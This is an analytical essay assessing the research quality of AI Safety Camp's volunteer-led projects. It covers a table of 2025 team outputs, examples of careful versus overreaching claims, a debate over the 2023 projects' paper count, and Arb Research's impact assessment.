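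Members can leave at any time, and a lead who loses three of four people in February can take that as a sign that something is wrong. But teams form in December, so anyone who leaves in February has probably missed the chance to join another. Many unhappy members probably stay and do less. AI Safety Camp reported in its announcement of the 2024 final presentations that a few projects had been cancelled, but didn't explain who had ended them or why. Some of these cancellations may have been good decisions that saved volunteers' time.

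Leads can also find their own advisers. Ellen's 2025 team, which studied whether people could control artificial general intelligence, listed Forrest Landry as supervisor and Anders Sandberg as research lead. The argument that interested Ellen came from Landry's writing, so Sandberg was probably the more independent check. Ellen knew both from years in the field. A second-year doctoral student with a new idea is more likely to need a suitable expert but less likely to know one.

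### Talks and peer review

At the 2024 presentations, each team gave a ten-minute talk, and anyone could join on Zoom. The organisers grouped the talks in blocks of five or six, then opened breakout rooms for questions. A listener might spot a bad assumption in ten minutes, but not a mistake in the code. The questions come too late to change the team's work during the camp, although they can help a team that plans to continue.

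Peer review is more thorough, but only teams that submit written work can get it. In 2025, Sonakshi Chauhan's team submitted a paper to AAAI, an AI conference. Other teams got different outside checks. Lovkush Agarwal's team, for example, wrote a template for Sakana's automated research system that became part of Sakana's official code. The maintainers had to think the template was worth including, which is better evidence of its quality than the team's own praise.

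### What the 2025 teams produced

After the tenth edition, AI Safety Camp published summaries from 27 teams. Almost all the teams listed a short talk at MAISU, apparently the edition's closing conference. The table shows what else they listed. The first person named is usually the lead, who is included in the number of people.

| Lead | Subject | People | Results listed, apart from the short talk |
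|---|---|---|---|
| Chris Gerrby | Growth of the PauseAI movement | 5 | Reports, email-writing tool |
| Marcel Mir | Course on legal liability for AI | 8 | Form for people interested in the course |
| Joep Meindertsma | Limits on computing power | 7 | Web page |
| Finn van der Velde | Stop AI | 2 | Campaign |
| Will Petillo | Ways of understanding language models | 5 | Series of posts |
| Remmelt Ellen | Limits to controlling AI | 5 | Poster, follow-up workshop |
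| Egg Syntax | Whether models can do science | 6 | Slides |
| Sohaib Imran | How models update beliefs | 5 | Paper, code |
| Sonakshi Chauhan | How models reason | 4 | Paper |
| Valentin Slepukhin | Models that process number series | 23 | Post, two tools |
| Kola Ayonrinde | How models represent concepts | 10 | Summary of one member's work |
| Alice Rigg | Methods for interpreting models | 7 | Post, code |
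| Shivam Raval | Detecting deception | 4 | Progress report, grant of computing time |
| Abram Demski | Trust between intelligent systems | 5 | Paper |
| Johannes Mayer | Theory of intelligence | 3 | Website |
| Matthias Mayer | Mathematics for interpretable AI | 3 | One document |
| Lukasz Bartoszcze | Representation engineering | 7 | Paper |
| Diogo Cruz | Attacks over several turns | 6 | Code |
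| Lovkush Agarwal | Automated safety research | 6 | Code, slides, draft post |
| Chris Leong | AI that gives wise advice | 4 | Separate list of results |
| Masaharu Mizumoto | Virtuous AI | 8 | Two documents |
| Nell Watson | Personal rules for AI agents | 5 | Five links |
| Sahil Kulshrestha | Autostructures | 16 | Slides, prototype, code |
| Claire Short | Brain activity and language models | 5 | Nothing |
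| Benjamin Kolb | Quantilizers | 5 | Nothing |
| Emily Lozhevych | Rights for AI systems | 6 | Tool for following research |
| Roland Pihlakas | Human values | 4 | Document, slides |

Four of the 27 teams (15%) listed a paper. Demski already had a draft before the camp, so at most three teams started a paper and finished it within a few months of the edition. These four teams had four to seven people each. The three largest teams had 49 places in total and listed no papers, though they may have been trying to produce something else.

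The organisers had counted 32 projects in this edition, so five seem to be missing. If those five produced nothing, seven of the 32 projects (22%) left nothing beyond a talk and a short summary. That rate may be acceptable for a cheap programme with volunteers, but anyone who reads only the published summaries will think the average project went better than it did.

The table is a poor guide to quality. Kolb's team reported that its quantilizers beat a common method in both of its tests, a clearer result than many of the teams with websites or code had. But it listed no paper, post or code, so outsiders can't check the result. Mir's project did list a form, but the form shows only that the team wanted to offer a course, not how good the course would be.

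Mir had done well as a team member the year before. That project began as a simple technical way for AI developers to disclose their training data, as the EU's AI Act would require. It ended as a submission to an EU AI Office consultation and attracted interest from artists' organisations. Mir called AISC a gate into AI governance and was about to start a job at the Center for Democracy and Technology. A project can therefore help a team member a lot, even if the project they later lead has less to show at the end of the camp.

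AI Safety Camp does not appear to have published a similar list for AISC11. When it does, readers can compare some of the results with the plans. For example, the team simulating a market in computing permits promised reusable code, a short paper and a checklist for regulators. Another team promised a report on the psychological risks of chatbots and two or three prototypes for reducing those risks.

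### From careful experiments to large claims

The teams' 2025 summaries also differ in how well their claims fit the work they describe. Alice Rigg's team of seven studied sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into simpler features but leave part of it unexplained. To find out what the unexplained part does, the team removed it during a grammar task, and the model could no longer do the task. Performance recovered completely when the team then restored a small group of features from later in the model.

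The team suggested that the unexplained part might contain half-finished features spread over several layers. It tried to build a tool to test this, got stuck, and described a test that someone else could run. Another experiment was inconclusive. The team also examined whether Gemma-2-2B, a small model, plans ahead when it writes code, and found that it often improvised where earlier researchers had reported planning in other models. A reader can tell which parts worked and which didn't, and a researcher could continue from where the team stopped.

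Chauhan's team of four interfered with the activity of language models and found that GPT-2 relied heavily on punctuation marks in several layers, a DeepSeek model in only one, and a Gemma model in none. If the team had tested only GPT-2, it might have wrongly concluded that language models in general depend on punctuation.

Roland Pihlakas's team of four ran a weaker experiment. It simulated two people with identical values and one assistant, who could not always help both at once. Chance decided who got help. One simulated person became stable and the other collapsed, and the team suggested that small differences in timing could have lasting effects.

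If each person instead had an even chance of collapsing, one would collapse and the other survive in half of all runs, so seeing this once shows very little. The team wrote that it needed more trials. A simulation with fixed rules should be easy to run a hundred times, and an experienced supervisor would probably have asked for this in the first week.

Mizumoto's team made the largest claims. After three months, it reported having shown that virtue ethics is superior to its two main rivals, duty-based ethics and consequentialism, a question philosophers have debated for centuries. It also wrote that its approach would be more effective and cheaper than current methods of making AI safe, although it had not yet trained a model with it. The team did real work, including more than 1,000 written dilemmas, and it called the project preliminary. But its conclusions went far beyond its evidence,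 and nobody seems to have persuaded it to tone them down before publication.

Claire Short's team made a smaller version of the same mistake. It found small correlations between recordings of brain activity and the internal activity of GPT-2, and said it needed more experiments to know whether they were real. But in the same summary, it talked about laying the groundwork for people to control language models with their brains in real time.

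All of these teams had the same organisers and went through the same selection process. Readers cannot find a bug in Rigg's code or a mistake in Chauhan's statistics from the summaries, so even the careful projects may be wrong. But claims that go well beyond the evidence are among the easiest problems for an outsider to catch, and an hour of review by an experienced reader before publication would remove many of them.

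### The argument about the 2023 projects

AI safety researcher Thomas Kwa questioned the quality of AISC's work in the discussion of the January 2024 funding appeal. He thought there was a more than 30% chance that funders had turned AISC down for good reasons. The organisers had listed eight papers from AISC projects, and Kwa pointed out that all but two were from 2021 or earlier. One of the newer papers appeared in a journal he considered second-tier, and the other in a workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. He thought this was a poor rate for a programme that had just had 52 participants.

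This count is weak evidence about junior leads. Six papers from 2018 to 2021 is one and a half a year, and two in the next two years is one a year, so one more paper would have removed the difference. The 2023 edition was the only one since 2021 that had used leads, and it had ended less than a year before the count. The four papers from the 2025 edition suggest that teams can produce papers under the lead model, though some of the four may not have passed peer review.

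Kwa and Ellen also disagreed about whether papers matter. Kwa regarded peer review as a basic check that research is new, clear and good enough. Ellen answered that AISC didn't ask teams to aim for selective journals or conferences, and that most groundbreaking AI safety research had first appeared elsewhere. Linsefors added that most of the programme's value came from what participants learned and did later. Both replies are reasonable, but a programme that doesn't use peer review needs another way to find out whether its research is any good, and the organisers' budget included no time for evaluation.

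Ellen pointed Kwa to a list of about 50 results from past editions and asked what he thought of them. Kwa didn't have the time, or the expertise in so many areas, to read them all. But he felt able to judge the post by Jeremy Gillen's 2023 team, because it cited his own work and he knew Gillen.

He thought the team's post was slightly weaker than one of his own, in both quality and amount of work. His had taken nine person-weeks, and he didn't consider it quite good enough to publish. He estimated that the team had spent 24 person-weeks (four people working half-time for 12 weeks), plus Gillen's time.

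A member of the team thought the true figure was 12 to 15 person-weeks, because they had worked about ten hours a week. This fits the team's size, since four people working ten hours a week for 12 weeks put in 480 hours, or 12 full-time weeks, and five people put in 15. By this count, the team spent about 1.3 to 1.7 times as long as Kwa on a slightly weaker post, rather than the 2.7 times he estimated.

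The team were also beginners, and the member had found it hard to do this work part-time. Kwa had no training in probability theory or statistics, but he thought he had been lucky to find a topic that didn't need it. His comparison suggests that the team were less productive than he was, as most people would expect of part-time beginners. It doesn't show that a senior mentor would have helped them do much better, and it is one reader's opinion of one post, judged against his own.

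Kwa also worried about the organisers' judgement. He pointed to posts Ellen had shared that other readers had rated very badly. Ellen replied that he should not have shared some of them because they were not polished enough, but he defended the argument behind them. Linsefors noted that she was responsible for most of the projects. Another commenter, who had first found Kwa's criticisms helpful, was partly reassured by this and thought that a shortage of papers was unsurprising in an introductory programme. Linsefors has since left the job, so the quality of the research projects in AISC11 depended more on Kralisch.

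### Leads' projects compared with mentors' projects

Lucius Bushnaq thought the projects that leads proposed for 2024 looked no worse on average than the mentors' projects in his own edition. He was apparently the sixth-edition participant who was impressed by the later projects. That commenter's AISC project had continued at the research organisation Apollo, and Bushnaq later gave the same history under his own name on AI Safety Camp's fundraising page.

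This is the most direct comparison anyone has made between the two formats, but it is limited. Bushnaq was a donor and had looked at the projects only briefly. The teams had just started, so he could compare their ideas but not their results. Habryka, who looked more closely at an edition with leads, thought its leads were much weaker than those in the past, but he didn't compare finished work either.

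AI Safety Camp says the sixth edition was the only one that relied on mentors, so it is also the wrong standard for most of the camp's history. In the first five editions, the organisers accepted participants, who then came up with ideas together and formed teams around the ones they liked. This was hard to organise, and some teams turned out to agree only superficially about what they wanted to do. An early-career lead with a written plan is a clear improvement on that. The lead model looks much worse when compared with MATS, where every participant has an established mentor.

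A participant in the sixth edition thought that, even with mentors, AISC's projects were of lower quality than those at MATS because the people were more junior, but guessed that AISC was about 50 times cheaper. Ellen considered the third and fourth editions the worst. He was burned out during the third, and the pandemic forced the organisers to move the fourth online. Neither had leads, so money and the state of the organisers may affect quality as much as the format does.

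Some people who like the programme still want better projects. Leong, who led the 2025 project on wise advice and gave one of the warmest accounts of leading a team, asked AISC to filter projects a bit more. He argued that newcomers would develop better judgement if every project had a strong explanation of how it would make a difference. Linsefors replied that AISC already required an explanation that made sense.

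She also expected people to disagree strongly about which projects were good and which were useless. If she's right, a stricter organiser would mostly impose one person's preferences. Nobody seems to have tested this, but five researchers could easily do so by each reading the 27 summaries from 2025 and marking the five best and five worst. If they mostly chose the same projects, AISC could improve quality by listening to them.

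### Arb Research's assessment

The organisers paid Arb Research, a research consultancy, for an impact assessment, which came out in 2024. Arb surveyed former participants and looked up what 101 people from the fourth, fifth and sixth editions later published. Arb was mainly interested in how many new AI safety researchers the programme had produced.

Arb received 24 survey replies. It based one of its cautious estimates on a total of 249 people, so fewer than 10% seem to have replied. Very few respondents reported bad experiences, and their complaints were about the success of projects and the organisation of teams, the two things a lead is supposed to take care of. But the replies came from different editions, and participants who had quit in frustration were probably less likely to fill in a survey years later.

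Of the 101 people whose careers Arb followed, 21 had published something on AI or AI safety after the camp and nothing before it. Arb judged that eight of them had plausibly changed careers because of AISC. We can't tell from these numbers whether leads supervise well, because the three editions Arb studied all took place before the lead model. One of them was the fourth, which Ellen thought was among the worst. An assessor found the 2023 edition large enough to be worth analysing separately, and that analysis would have been much more useful here.

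Arb considered the quality of the research too difficult to judge, partly because it is often unclear how much a piece of work contributes to safety and how much to making AI more capable. It counted publications instead, so a careful paper had the same weight as a careless one.

Arb acknowledged that its assessment was not fully independent. Its directors had taken part in AISC, and the organisers could comment before publication. Sam Holton, who had no connection with the programme, did the main investigation. Linsefors said the organisers had asked for an honest evaluation and had not tried to influence it. A critic replied that people rarely say harsh things in public about someone who is paying them, and Ellen agreed that readers should read the report with some scepticism. The lack of information about leads is a bigger problem, because even a fully independent assessor could not have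 supplied it from the same data.

In a comment on *Funding case AI Safety Camp*, Ellen, one of the organisers, invited people to share setbacks and bad experiences. Linsefors reported only one participant with regrets, but others may have kept quiet. Even so, she thought many people would learn more on a weak project than by themselves.

### A project that lasted

The AI Standards Lab, which grew out of Koen Holtman's 2023 project, is the best evidence that a volunteer team can produce something lasting. The policy project from the 2023 edition, almost certainly Holtman's, received $10,000 from a funder the organisers listed only as "NL", $184,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and $200,000 each from Open Philanthropy and a fund called AISTOF. Support from several funders with different tastes is a better sign than one large grant would be.

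Ariel Gil of the Lab thinks that without AISC he would have started full-time work in the field at least a year later. He argued that AISC suits important projects that would not yet convince a funder, because volunteers can produce first results that make it easier to raise money. The Lab's history fits this argument, although Gil was writing to help AISC raise money.

The Lab is a poor example of a project without senior supervision, because Holtman was already on the committee writing the standards. The committee also reviewed the team's drafts and could reject any text that was badly written or outside the law. Most AISC leads have neither Holtman's experience nor a committee to review their drafts.
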